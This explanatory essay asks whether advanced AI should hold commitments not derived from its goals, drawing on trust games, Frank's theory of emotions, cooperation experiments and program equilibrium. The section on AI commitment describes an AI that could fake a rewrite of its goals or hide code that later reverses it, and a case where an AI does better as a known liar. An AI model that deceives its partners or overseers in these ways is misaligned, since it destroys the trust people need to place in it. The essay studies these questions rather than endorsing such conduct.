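# Should advanced AI hold commitments that are not derived from its goals?

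## What is a commitment that is not derived from goals?

A commitment is a choice that an agent intends to stick to even if another option later looks better. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve some aim, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Promises and contracts are familiar examples of commitments. Economists and philosophers have long disputed why an agent that cares about results would want to bind itself, and whether it makes sense to keep a commitment once doing so clearly leaves the agent worse off. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) foresaw machine agents that act for particular people and affect others in the process. Whoever builds such an agent has to decide what its commitments will be based on.

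Two AI systems that buy supplies for two firms might each promise a supplier to pay on Friday for goods that arrive on Monday. Both pay on Friday, so their records look identical. The first pays because it calculates that keeping the money isn't worth the lost orders and the risk of a lawsuit. The second pays because it promised to. If the supplier were about to close for good, with no one left to sue or spread the story, the first system's calculation would favor keeping the money, and it would do so, while the second would still pay.

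The calculating system's conduct is derived from its goals, because it works out afresh in each case what would best serve them. The goals need not be selfish. Liberman (2020) describes straightforward act consequentialism, a position in moral philosophy which holds that people ought to keep promises because, and only so far as, meeting the expectations they have raised leads to better results than disappointing them. A benevolent agent of that kind would also leave the supplier unpaid if the money did enough good elsewhere.

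A commitment that is not derived from goals, or a non-instrumental commitment, is a standing disposition that a system follows for its own sake and not as a means to some further goal. Fessler and Quintelier call the human version subjective commitment in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*. They argue that someone who does a job for the pay is not committed to the job, and at most is committed to earning money. Similarly, the normative power view of promising, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in its entry on promises, holds that people who promise bind themselves directly, not through social conventions or the other party's expectations.

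An agent's reason for keeping a commitment does not determine whether the commitment has exceptions. An unconditional commitment holds whatever others do and whatever the consequences. A defeasible commitment lapses on stated grounds, though never merely because breaking it would benefit the agent. Ordinary promises are defeasible, since the person who received the promise can release the one who made it. A system could keep promises for their own sake and still drop a promise to a supplier as soon as the supplier releases it. An unconditional commitment can also be derived from goals. A general who burns his boats has bound himself to stay whatever the enemy does, for purely strategic reasons.

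A commitment's effects depend on when it applies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one player can solve the problem by committing to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would not work, because the other player could take advantage of it by cheating.

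Some philosophers define commitment more strictly. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) holds that an agent committed to a norm must be disposed to conform to it and also ready to criticise itself when it falls short and to try to do better. That readiness matters for whether anyone can hold an AI system responsible, but a supplier deciding whether to ship the goods only needs the system to be disposed to conform.

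A promise-keeping system differs from a calculating one because it does not need to establish afresh that honesty is useful each time it acts honestly. A sceptic may reply that it just has one more goal, keeping promises, and calculates like everyone else. The economist Ken Binmore makes a similar argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. He holds that if players care about the team they belong to, the analyst should include that concern in the payoffs, and may then find that they were playing a different game all along. Amartya Sen instead treated commitment as a motive distinct from both self-interest and sympathy, in a 1977 article summarised by Peter and Schmid (2005) in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. The choice between these views matters little here, because the two systems still differ even if we model the honest one as suffering a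 private penalty for every broken promise. The payoffs below count only what an agent wants apart from keeping its word.

### The trust game

A small game quantifies the loss from recomputing. A partner first decides whether to trust the agent. If the partner does, the agent either honours or betrays that trust.

| What happens | Partner gets | Agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The partner does not trust | 1 | 1 |
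| The partner trusts, the agent honours it | 3 | 3 |
| The partner trusts, the agent betrays it | 0 | 5 |

The partner might be the supplier, who trusts by shipping before payment. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, give the general form of this game. Both players get zero when there is no trust. Betrayal must leave the first mover below zero, honoured trust must bring both players the same gain, and betrayal must bring the second mover more than that gain. The table fits this form, since subtracting 1 from every number gives −1 for the betrayed first mover, 2 for each player when trust is honoured, and 4 for the second mover who betrays. The experimental version dates from Berg and colleagues in 1995, but Isoni and Sugden trace the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 discussed a prisoner of war whose captor frees him in return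 for a promise to send a ransom from home.

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define in *Game Theory* as finding the best choice for whoever moves last, taking that choice as given, and working back towards the beginning. Here the agent moves last. Once the partner has trusted it, the agent gets 5 by betraying and 3 by honouring the trust, so an agent that recomputes will betray. A partner who knows how the agent decides expects 0 from trusting and 1 from not trusting, and so does not trust. Each then gets 1, which is less than the 3 the agent would have got if the partner had trusted it and it had honoured that trust.

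Saying "I promise" does not help, because it does not change the payoffs of 5 and 3. Good intentions do not help either, because even an agent that fully means at the outset to honour any trust it receives will recompute when its turn comes. Trusting is worthwhile for the partner if the probability that the agent honours the trust is above one third, because the expected payoff, 3 times that probability, is then more than the sure payoff of 1. But a partner who knows the payoffs and knows that the agent recomputes will put that probability at zero.

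Backward induction has a known weakness in longer games. Predicting a rational player's late moves may require imagining a point that rational players would never reach, and anyone who found herself there would have reason to doubt that the others were rational. The two-move trust game avoids this problem because nobody moves after the agent, whose payoffs of 5 and 3 therefore do not depend on any belief about the partner. The argument does assume that the agent cares only about the numbers in the table, and people often do not. Isoni and Sugden cite evidence from 2003 that people are more likely to give up money for another player's sake when that player has just trusted them than when they face the same choice without having been trusted.

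### Gaining by giving up an option

The agent in this game would do better if it could not betray its partner. The partner would then trust it, and the agent would end with 3 instead of 1. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) built a theory of negotiation on this idea, which he put as "weakness is often strength".

His best-known example concerns a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he will refuse it, and a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. An extra option can never hurt an agent that faces only the weather, because the agent can ignore it, but it can hurt an agent when others respond to what they see it is able to do.

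The house buyer uses his commitment to pressure the seller, whereas a promise is a commitment that the other side wants. Schelling's example is the legal "right" of corporations to be sued, which looks like a liability to a company already in court but is what makes it possible for the company to borrow in the first place. Economists call the standpoint before others have responded to the agent ex ante, and the standpoint afterward ex post. Ex ante, the agent in the trust game does better with a commitment, getting 3 instead of 1. Ex post, when the partner has already trusted and only the agent's act remains, the same commitment leaves the agent with 3 when it could have had 5. Both judgments are correct, because the ex ante one compares whole courses of play, including the partner's response, while the ex post one compares only the agent's final acts and takes the partner's trust as given.

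A commitment device is anything, inside or outside an agent, that makes it carry out a promise or threat it would otherwise abandon. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft devices, which change an agent's incentives, from hard ones, which remove options. In the trust game, a fine of more than 2 for betrayal would be a soft device, because it would lower the payoff for betrayal from 5 to below 3. A payment system that released the money automatically would be a hard device.

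Agents often welcome devices that hold them to their promises. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two poachers plan to kill a rare antelope. One will drive the animal towards the other, who will shoot it, load it onto a truck and share the proceeds. The shooter could drive off with the antelope, and his accomplice could not easily complain to the police, so the accomplice won't agree to the plan. He will agree if he can first fit the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off. The shooter wants the alarm too, because without it his accomplice would not trust his promise to share, and neither of them would get the antelope.

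When an agent expects future dealings, concern for its reputation can give it a reason to keep its word. Hobbes thought it rational for a freed prisoner to pay his promised ransom for this reason. Schelling added that parties who don't trust each other on a large matter can split it into small instalments, so that each always has later dealings to lose. These arrangements change the agent's incentives but not how it decides, so they work only where someone can detect a betrayal and make the agent worse off for it. Schelling lists promises they don't cover, including a promise to sell one's vote in a secret ballot and an employee's promise not to steal from stock. James (2001) raises a different problem in *The Trust Paradox*. If a partner relies on someone only because incentives keep that person in line, the partner is no longer very vulnerable to betrayal, and trust requires that vulnerability.

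A non-instrumental commitment could do the same job from within the agent, and would keep working when nobody was watching. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) recounts how later writers extended Schelling's idea about commitment to human emotions. Fessler and Quintelier decline to count emotions as commitment devices because, they argue, doing so splits one person into a strategist who arranges the feelings and a second self who has them. That objection is fair for people, but the split is real for an AI system, because a designer shapes in advance the dispositions on which the system will later act.

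### Does it pay, is it rational, should anyone build it in?

When we ask whether an agent in the trust game should be trustworthy, "should" can mean three different things, and the answer can differ for each.

Whether the commitment benefits the agent, judged in advance by the agent's own goals, depends on its partner. If the partner can recognise the commitment, the agent gets 3 instead of 1. If the partner trusts nobody, the commitment makes no difference. If the partner trusts everybody, the agent ends up 2 worse off, because it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by cheating.

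Whether it is rational to act on the commitment is still a question about the agent and its goals, but it arises ex post, after the partner has given its trust. Acting on the commitment may be irrational even if having it is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a story by Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to shoot him and the children anyway, to leave no witnesses. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and since threats no longer move him, the robber's best course is to leave. It was rational to take the drug. Under its influence, the man tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children, which is irrational even though it helps save them.

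In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The payment depends only on the intention, so once the money has arrived, drinking the toxin would only make you ill. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that serves it best overall, and therefore drinks. Others find this conclusion absurd, and the disagreement is unresolved.

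Whether a designer should instil the commitment depends partly on how it affects other people. The firm that uses an AI purchasing system, not the system itself, gets the 3 for honouring trust or the 5 for betraying it, and a betrayed supplier gets the 0. The firm might want a system that others can trust or, in a market full of gullible suppliers, one that cheats. A designer who counts both sides would favour honoured trust, which yields 6 in total, compared with 5 for betrayal and 2 for no trust. But the table leaves out people outside the game. The alarm on the truck is good for both poachers and bad for the park, and Schelling's examples of people who want to make binding promises include oligopolists who want to hold one another to a price agreement. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperation can be used to exclude others and is closely related to skill at coercion.

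A designer might therefore refuse a commitment that would benefit both the agent and its user, yet instil one that benefits neither, such as honesty towards people who could never detect a lie. The designer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree about the toxin puzzle, just as a bank can fit a time lock to its vault without a theory of whether it is rational for the vault to stay shut. The comparison is limited because a capable AI system, unlike a lock, can reconsider whether to keep its word.

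## When does an agent gain by being sincerely honest or loyal?

People can reconsider their promises too, and they often keep them anyway. The economists Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, proposed that emotions hold people to courses of action they would drop on calculation alone. Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Guilt stops people from cheating a partner when cheating would benefit them. Anger makes victims of cheating retaliate even if they lose more by retaliating than they can recover. Affection keeps people with a friend or spouse after they find a better prospect.

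Taken alone, each of these feelings puts its owner at a disadvantage. The benefit comes through other people, who see signs of the feeling and respond to them. Frank's example is the blush. It can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but it makes a known blusher a much more attractive partner wherever trust matters. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) summarises the theory as follows: the emotion that moves people to be generous also produces the display, and others can rely on the display because it is hard to fake.

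An agent therefore gains from a conscience only if it is real and others can detect it. Someone who only pretends to have one will cheat when given the chance, and if signs of a conscience are hard to fake, others won't trust them beforehand. If the conscience is real but nobody can detect it, its owner is treated like everyone else and also gives up the gains from cheating.

A person can be honest without knowing what guilt is for. Reed and DeScioli point out that disgust kept people away from germs long before anyone knew germs existed. Guilt may likewise have spread because it won our ancestors trading partners, but a person who feels guilty isn't thinking about trading partners. On this account, an honest person's commitment to honesty is non-instrumental, even though its benefits explain why people have it.

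Most research on the evolution of cooperation has instead explained it by kinship or repeated dealings. In *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (2021), Matthijs van Veelen, who studies evolution and behaviour at the University of Amsterdam, argues that researchers, himself included, had been modelling the wrong game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players move at once. Humans live by planning ahead together, so one party often has to commit resources before the other acts, as in the trust game. In that game, a real preference for rewarding trust can benefit the person who holds it, even when the players are unrelated and will never meet again.

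### How visible does honesty have to be?

Suppose some agents in the trust game are honest and always honour trust, while others are opportunists who recompute and betray. The partner trusts the agents it judges to be honest. It judges an agent's type correctly with probability q, which measures how visible the type is.

An honest agent gets 3 if the partner recognises it, which happens with probability q, and 1 if the partner mistakes it for an opportunist, so its expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. An opportunist gets 5 if it fools the partner, which happens with probability 1 − q, and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q. The honest agent does better when 1 + 2q > 5 − 4q, which simplifies to q > 2/3.

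| Chance of a correct judgment (q) | Honest agent expects | Opportunist expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

At q = 0.5 the partner's guess is no better than a coin toss, and the honest agent earns 1 less on average than the opportunist. At q = 0.9 the honest agent earns twice as much as the opportunist. Gauthier calls agents translucent when others can tell their real disposition better than by chance but not with certainty. Translucency alone doesn't make honesty more profitable here, since opportunists still earn more when q is between 0.5 and 2/3.

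The 2/3 threshold depends on these payoffs. A partner's trust is worth 2 to an honest agent and 4 to an opportunist, so an honest agent does better only if partners trust honest agents more than twice as often as they trust opportunists. If the payoff from betrayal were 4 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.6. If it were 21, the threshold would rise to about 0.91. An agent whose honesty is visible enough to benefit it in small dealings may therefore not benefit from honesty in large ones.

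### Why opportunists survive

So far, judging an agent has taken the partner no time or effort. Suppose instead that a partner can learn an agent's type for certain, but the time and effort this takes reduce the partner's payoff by 0.25. Let h be the share of agents who are honest. A partner who refuses everyone gets 1. A partner who trusts everyone without inspecting them gets 3h. A partner who inspects everyone and trusts only honest agents gets 3h + (1 − h) − 0.25, or 0.75 + 2h.

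Partners do better by inspecting than by trusting blindly when h, the share of honest agents, is below 75 per cent, and better than by refusing everyone when h is above 12.5 per cent. Between those two figures, partners inspect, honest agents get 3 and opportunists get 1, so honesty spreads, whether because successful agents leave more offspring or because others copy them. Above 75 per cent, opportunists are so rare that inspecting isn't worth giving up 0.25. Partners stop inspecting, opportunists get 5 while honest agents get 3, and the number of opportunists grows again.

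The honest share therefore settles near 75 per cent. About half of partners inspect at that point, because an opportunist then gets 1 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 3, which is what an honest agent gets. The honest share rises if inspecting takes less from a partner's payoff, and would settle near 90 per cent if it took only 0.1. But as long as inspecting takes anything, some opportunists remain. And if honest agents start out below 12.5 per cent, partners refuse everyone and both types earn 1, so honesty has no advantage that would help it spread.

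*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes Frank's own model as a Prisoner's Dilemma played once between partners in a joint venture, where honest people don't cheat even when nobody can punish them for it. Both players have a type, whereas in the trust game only the agent does. Posture, breathing and facial muscles give clues to a player's type, but these clues vary by degree, so they separate honest people from cheats only statistically. Cooperators have to spend resources to recognise one another.

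The result is again a mixture of honest people and cheats. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that if everyone is honest, nobody has reason to watch for cheats, so cheats thrive. If nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people work hard to find each other and profit from dealing together. Honesty can therefore spread even when few people are honest. It can't do so in the trust game above, because a partner there meets one agent and can only accept or refuse it.

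Economists who study the evolution of preferences have more general results. They distinguish the material payoffs that determine which agents multiply from the preferences on which the agents act, while ordinary game theory treats the two as the same. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published theorems of this kind in 2007 for players who meet at random. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of behaving would make everyone better off if everyone adopted it. A population of cheats in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore unstable, because newcomers who cheat the cheats but cooperate with each other would do better than the existing population.

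If players can't see one another's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which no player could gain materially by changing only their own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means everyone cheats. A taste for honesty gives no material advantage because other players can't respond to it. If players see one another's preferences almost every time, the result about visible preferences still holds for outcomes in which everyone takes one definite action. The evidence below suggests that people read one another much less reliably than that.

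### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank tested his premise with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, in an experiment described in *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016). Ninety-nine students who did not know each other talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. If one player cheated and the other cooperated, the cheater got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. If both cooperated they got $2 each, and if both cheated they got $1 each. The players could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Each then predicted what the other two would do. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain, even though anyone planning to cheat had a reason to seem cooperative.

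Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments and pooled the results with those of the 1993 study and two others. In one of their three, players' predictions showed no sign of accuracy. Across all six, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner cheated (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). The analysis left out players who had announced that they would cheat, because their partners believed them.

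If people are equally good at recognising both types, an odds ratio of 2.2 corresponds to a q of about 0.6 in the trust game. The threshold of 2/3 corresponds to an odds ratio of 4, which lies outside the confidence interval. At q = 0.6, an honest agent would expect a payoff of 2.2 and an opportunist 2.6. Real players also predicted cooperation too often, which helps opportunists. The comparison is rough because the threshold depends on the payoffs, and at the lower temptation of 4 the two types would do about equally well. Still, it shows how people can read strangers better than chance, yet not well enough for honest agents to do better than opportunists.

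A direct comparison of earnings supports the same conclusion. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher report that people predicted one another's choices better than chance. But selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate when they expect the other player to, and Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that evolution would favour the selfish players. Frank replied in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005) that neither their theory nor their experiments threatened his hypothesis.

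Frank's theory is more plausible among people who know each other better than two strangers do after half an hour. He, Gilovich and Regan expected predictions to improve with better contact, for instance in smaller groups, and the one failure among the six experiments involved the largest groups. There is little evidence about acquaintances. In a 2002 experiment that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed, the few players who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in one of the Sparks team's own experiments, acquaintances did no better than chance.

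The ability also seems to depend on people knowing what to look for. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then chose, for each of the others, whether to keep $3 or hand it over, in which case the experimenters doubled it. About two thirds of the choices were to hand it over. When the students guessed how the others had treated them, they got 109 of 206 guesses right, compared with 108 expected by chance. They seem largely to have projected their own choices onto the others, since 87 per cent of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice towards that person.

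Manson and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. Players who know about the game and can discuss it have to detect lies, which is a different task from detecting cheats. People in the 1993 experiment may have detected insincere promises while learning little about anyone's general character. That would still help the partner in the trust game, who needs to know only whether the agent will keep this promise.

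### Is it really a commitment?

Successfully predicting who will cooperate doesn't show why they do. They might be calculating that someone will find out what they did. Sparks and colleagues note that pictures of eyes make people more cooperative in anonymous games, and that students at the same university who have just talked for half an hour may suspect they will meet again. Collins, who otherwise admires Frank's book, raises a similar objection to it: people adjust their behavior to the chance of being caught and the size of the reward, so calculation can sometimes produce the behavior that Frank attributes to emotion.

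A person who keeps their word only when they might be caught is an opportunist in the sense used above, but may still have a real conscience. Suppose guilt feels as bad to someone as losing 1.5. Betraying a partner in secret is then worth 3.5 to them, more than the 3 from honouring the trust, so they betray. If there is also a one-in-five chance of being caught and losing 3, betrayal is worth only 2.9, so they honour the trust. The guilt is the same in both cases, and without it the risk of being caught would not have been enough to prevent the betrayal. So the evidence on detection counts against the idea that people are honest whatever the incentives, but it doesn't settle whether they value honesty for its own sake.

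Frank argued that guilt first served as a check on impatience. People give too much weight to immediate gains, and guilt counteracts this, so that a tempted person acts more like someone who cares properly about future dealings. On his account, guilt originally worked alongside reputation, and others came to read its outward signs only later.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object that Frank has to rely on constrained maximization, Gauthier's idea that a rational agent cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when cheating would pay. They accept Binmore's argument that no consistent mathematics can describe games in which players reason this way. They think Frank noticed something real about emotions, but they see an emotion as a social signal rather than an inner state. The signal gets its meaning from shared conventions and helps people settle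 which game they are playing. On their view, emotions can commit people in an assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Binmore's own point that players' concerns belong in the payoffs is a good answer to the objection about mathematics. If cheating a cooperator in the 1993 experiment makes a player feel as bad as losing $1.50, the $3 for cheating is worth only $1.50 to that player, who therefore prefers the $2 from cooperating. The player would still rather cheat a cheat and get $1 than cooperate with one and get nothing. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in dollars but an assurance game in terms of what two such players want. The players still maximise in the ordinary way, and the theorems on the evolution of preferences rest on the same separation between material payoffs and preferences. Ross and Dumouchel are right that an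 emotion can't make a player act against everything the player wants, but Frank's theory needs only that the emotion changes what the player wants.

The view of emotions as conventions also has a practical problem. Conventional signals work well among players who all want to cooperate, since none of them gains much by misleading the others, but they offer little protection against an opportunist who has learned the convention.

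### Faking the signs

Biologists use the term "green beard" for a trait that marks its bearer as generous towards others with the same trait. The standard worry is the false beard, a mutant that has the beard without the generosity. According to Koliofotis, critics found this weakness in Frank's 1987 model, which includes honest people who look honest and cheats who look dishonest, but leaves out cheats who look honest. Once the model includes them, they spread and drive cooperation to extinction. Manson and colleagues report a related objection, that making the signal harder for cheats to produce only delays the problem, because natural selection would favour any mutation that let cheats produce it easily.

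Some people are good at faking. Collins mentions psychopaths who can appear trustworthy. In the experiment by Manson and colleagues, players were, if anything, more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits, once the analysis controlled for the players' own choices. Reed and DeScioli describe a bargaining experiment in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole dollar. The second player first sent a demand for 70 per cent, with a short video of her face. Proposers offered more when the face looked angry. The researchers had trained an actress for the video and fixed the message in advance, so an angry look led to better offers even though no player was really angry.

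Frank's defence, as Collins reports it, is that people would stop relying on emotional signals if cheats could easily copy them, so people's reliance on them suggests that copying is hard. Collins doubts this because emotions seem easy to fake. Perhaps fakers fail to take over because people find them out later, but then it is mainly reputation that stops them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between reading other people and manipulating them. Such a race could end in a standoff or with either ability ahead.

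Koliofotis offers a different defence, the red-beard explanation, which sets aside Frank's formal model and builds on the book's account of emotions. If a single brain mechanism, such as the one behind sympathy, causes both the cooperative behaviour and the facial expression, a mutation that removes the cooperation must alter that mechanism and so also change the expression. The signal therefore stays reliable even if sending it is no great burden and cheats face no threat of punishment.

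Koliofotis answers two objections. The first is that a mutation might remove emotion, expression and cooperation together, so that people no longer give anything up to help others. He replies that people with the emotion gain more from their partners' response than they lose by helping, so the mutation would leave them worse off. The second is that cooperation and expression might depend on separate mechanisms, so that one could change without the other. He replies that evolution usually modifies existing parts, so the two probably share some, and a change to a shared part would affect both.

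The second reply is weaker than the first. Even if looking sympathetic and acting on sympathy depend on some of the same parts, a mutation could still change a part they don't share, and skilled fakers are evidence that people can do the first without the second. Koliofotis can allow for some fakers, since he requires only that cooperators and cheats look different on average. But the size of the difference matters, because opportunists still do better in the trust game if it gives partners a q of 0.6. His argument also depends on how human bodies evolved. A developer could give an AI system a warm and sincere manner without any disposition to honour trust, so a partner could learn very little from the manner alone.

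## Can an AI show others that its commitment is real?

A warm manner is weak evidence of how an AI system will act, so anyone dealing with one needs other evidence. They could look at its track record, read its code, examine its internal workings, find out whether it is a copy of a system they know, or take its developer's word. An honest system also benefits from such evidence, because others will trust it for being honest only if they can tell that it is.

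### Rewriting goals in order to be believed

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an advanced AI might change what it wants for this reason. In their example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Like the partner in the trust game, she foresees that the AI won't want to keep its word afterwards, so she is mean. The AI would do better, even by its old goals, if it could visibly rewrite its utility function (the formula that ranks outcomes by how much the AI wants them) so that breaking its word counted as a large loss. Alice would then believe the promise.

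Normally an AI would resist changes to its goals, because it judges them by the goals it already has. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if its goal became making thumbtacks. Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an exception: the AI expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An AI powerful enough to ignore everyone else fails the second condition, so the argument is no reassurance in that case.

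An AI that can rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, since after cheating someone it can make itself honest and win its partners back. Partners who know this will rely less on its reputation, so even an AI with a good reputation may still need to rewrite itself to convince them. And once everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, they will hold it against the AI if it doesn't.

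Miller and colleagues think honesty can sometimes leave an AI worse off. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. If the AI is a known liar, the attacker can't believe anything it says about the castle, so it always raids the fields. If the AI can't lie, it will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so its silence reveals a weak one, which the attacker destroys. The AI therefore loses the castle half the time. If losing the castle is more than twice as bad as a raid, the AI is better off as a known liar.

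The third condition, that others can observe the AI's goals, is the hardest to meet. The AI would serve its old goals even better if it could fake the change, or make the change and hide a program that later reversed it. Others will suspect both, and Miller and colleagues accept that this makes the rewrite less useful. They suggest that AIs could show each other their code, or let a program they agree on examine it and report only their goals. This assumes that the code contains a utility function. A language model has no such formula, only weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its behaviour.

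*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case about people. It describes two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for organs because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob, a consequentialist, wouldn't do it because the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would rather have Andrew operate on them, because Bob could kill a patient if he underestimated the risk or correctly saw that there was none.

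If patients can partly see the surgeons' motives, Bob loses patients, and so loses money he could put to good use. By his own standards, he should therefore adopt a side constraint against murder, which is a limit on what he may do rather than an outcome he tries to bring about. According to the essay, this holds only if the gain in trust outweighs the good that the constraint will sometimes prevent. The change must also be nearly irrevocable, or others will expect Bob to undo it when enough is at stake. The essay leaves open which AI systems the argument applies to.

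One reader asked in the comments why Bob wouldn't just pretend to be like Andrew. Another replied that people read each other too well for that. A further comment objected that the paper doesn't explain how to make such a change or how to prove it to others. Its one suggestion, to lean into common-sense moral intuitions, doesn't make anything irrevocable. The objection is a good one, because strangers predicted each other poorly in the experiments on cooperation. Making the change is easier for an AI than for Bob, because a developer can at least try to train the constraint in, but proving it is harder because nobody has a lifetime's practice at reading AI systems.

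### Programs that read each other

Computer programs have one advantage over surgeons, which is that others can read them. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player hands in a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's text. Say that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual cheating gives each 1, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Consider a program that does the following:

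1. Compare the other program's text with its own.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, cheat.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program will cheat. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The players cooperate in a game they play only once, with no reputation at stake and nobody to enforce a contract.

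The weakness is that the two programs must have identical text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two will cheat each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a test of behaviour. Its program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and cheats otherwise. If FairBot's rules of proof are sound, no program can cheat it while it cooperates.

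Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. This can be proved from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, which both programs find before cooperating.

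FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would cheat a program that always cheats.

| Program | Meets its copy | Meets its equivalent in another language | Meets one that always cooperates | Meets one that always cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
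| Identical-text program | Both cooperate | Both cheat | It cheats the other | Both cheat |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cheat |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | It cheats the other | Both cheat |

An unconditional cooperator therefore does badly against PrudentBot even though its good intentions are fully visible.

The original proofs put no limit on how long a program can search, but later work showed that FairBot's method also works with a large enough finite limit. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will cheat. With a large enough search limit, two copies of this program cheat each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. Löb's theorem, which leads two FairBots to cooperate, here leads both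 copies to cheat, because a proof that both cheat would make both cheat.

The trust game avoids this circularity because the partner moves first, so only the agent's program has to be read. A supplier would have good reason to ship if they could read a buyer's program and see that it pays for every delivery, with no step for reconsidering payment.

### Why this does not carry over to neural networks

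Comparing two networks' weights is easy, but networks that behave alike can have quite different weights, and any further training breaks the match. The same weights can also behave differently under different instructions. FairBot needs a proof about behaviour, and billions of weights provide little basis for one. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) names three more obstacles. Full transparency is rare in practice. It also allows many equilibria, some worse for the players than no transparency. Finally, at least one network would have to take as input a network at least as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

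The same paper proposes that agents see only one number that measures how differently they make the decision at hand. Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3, and cheating gives the cheater 1. Each player sets a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is at or below it. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players set the threshold at 1, they always cooperate and get 3 each. If one player lowers it to 0.9, that player cheats 20 per cent of the time, but the resulting gap makes the other player cheat 10 per cent of the time. The first player's payoff falls to 2.9, so that player has no incentive to lower the threshold.

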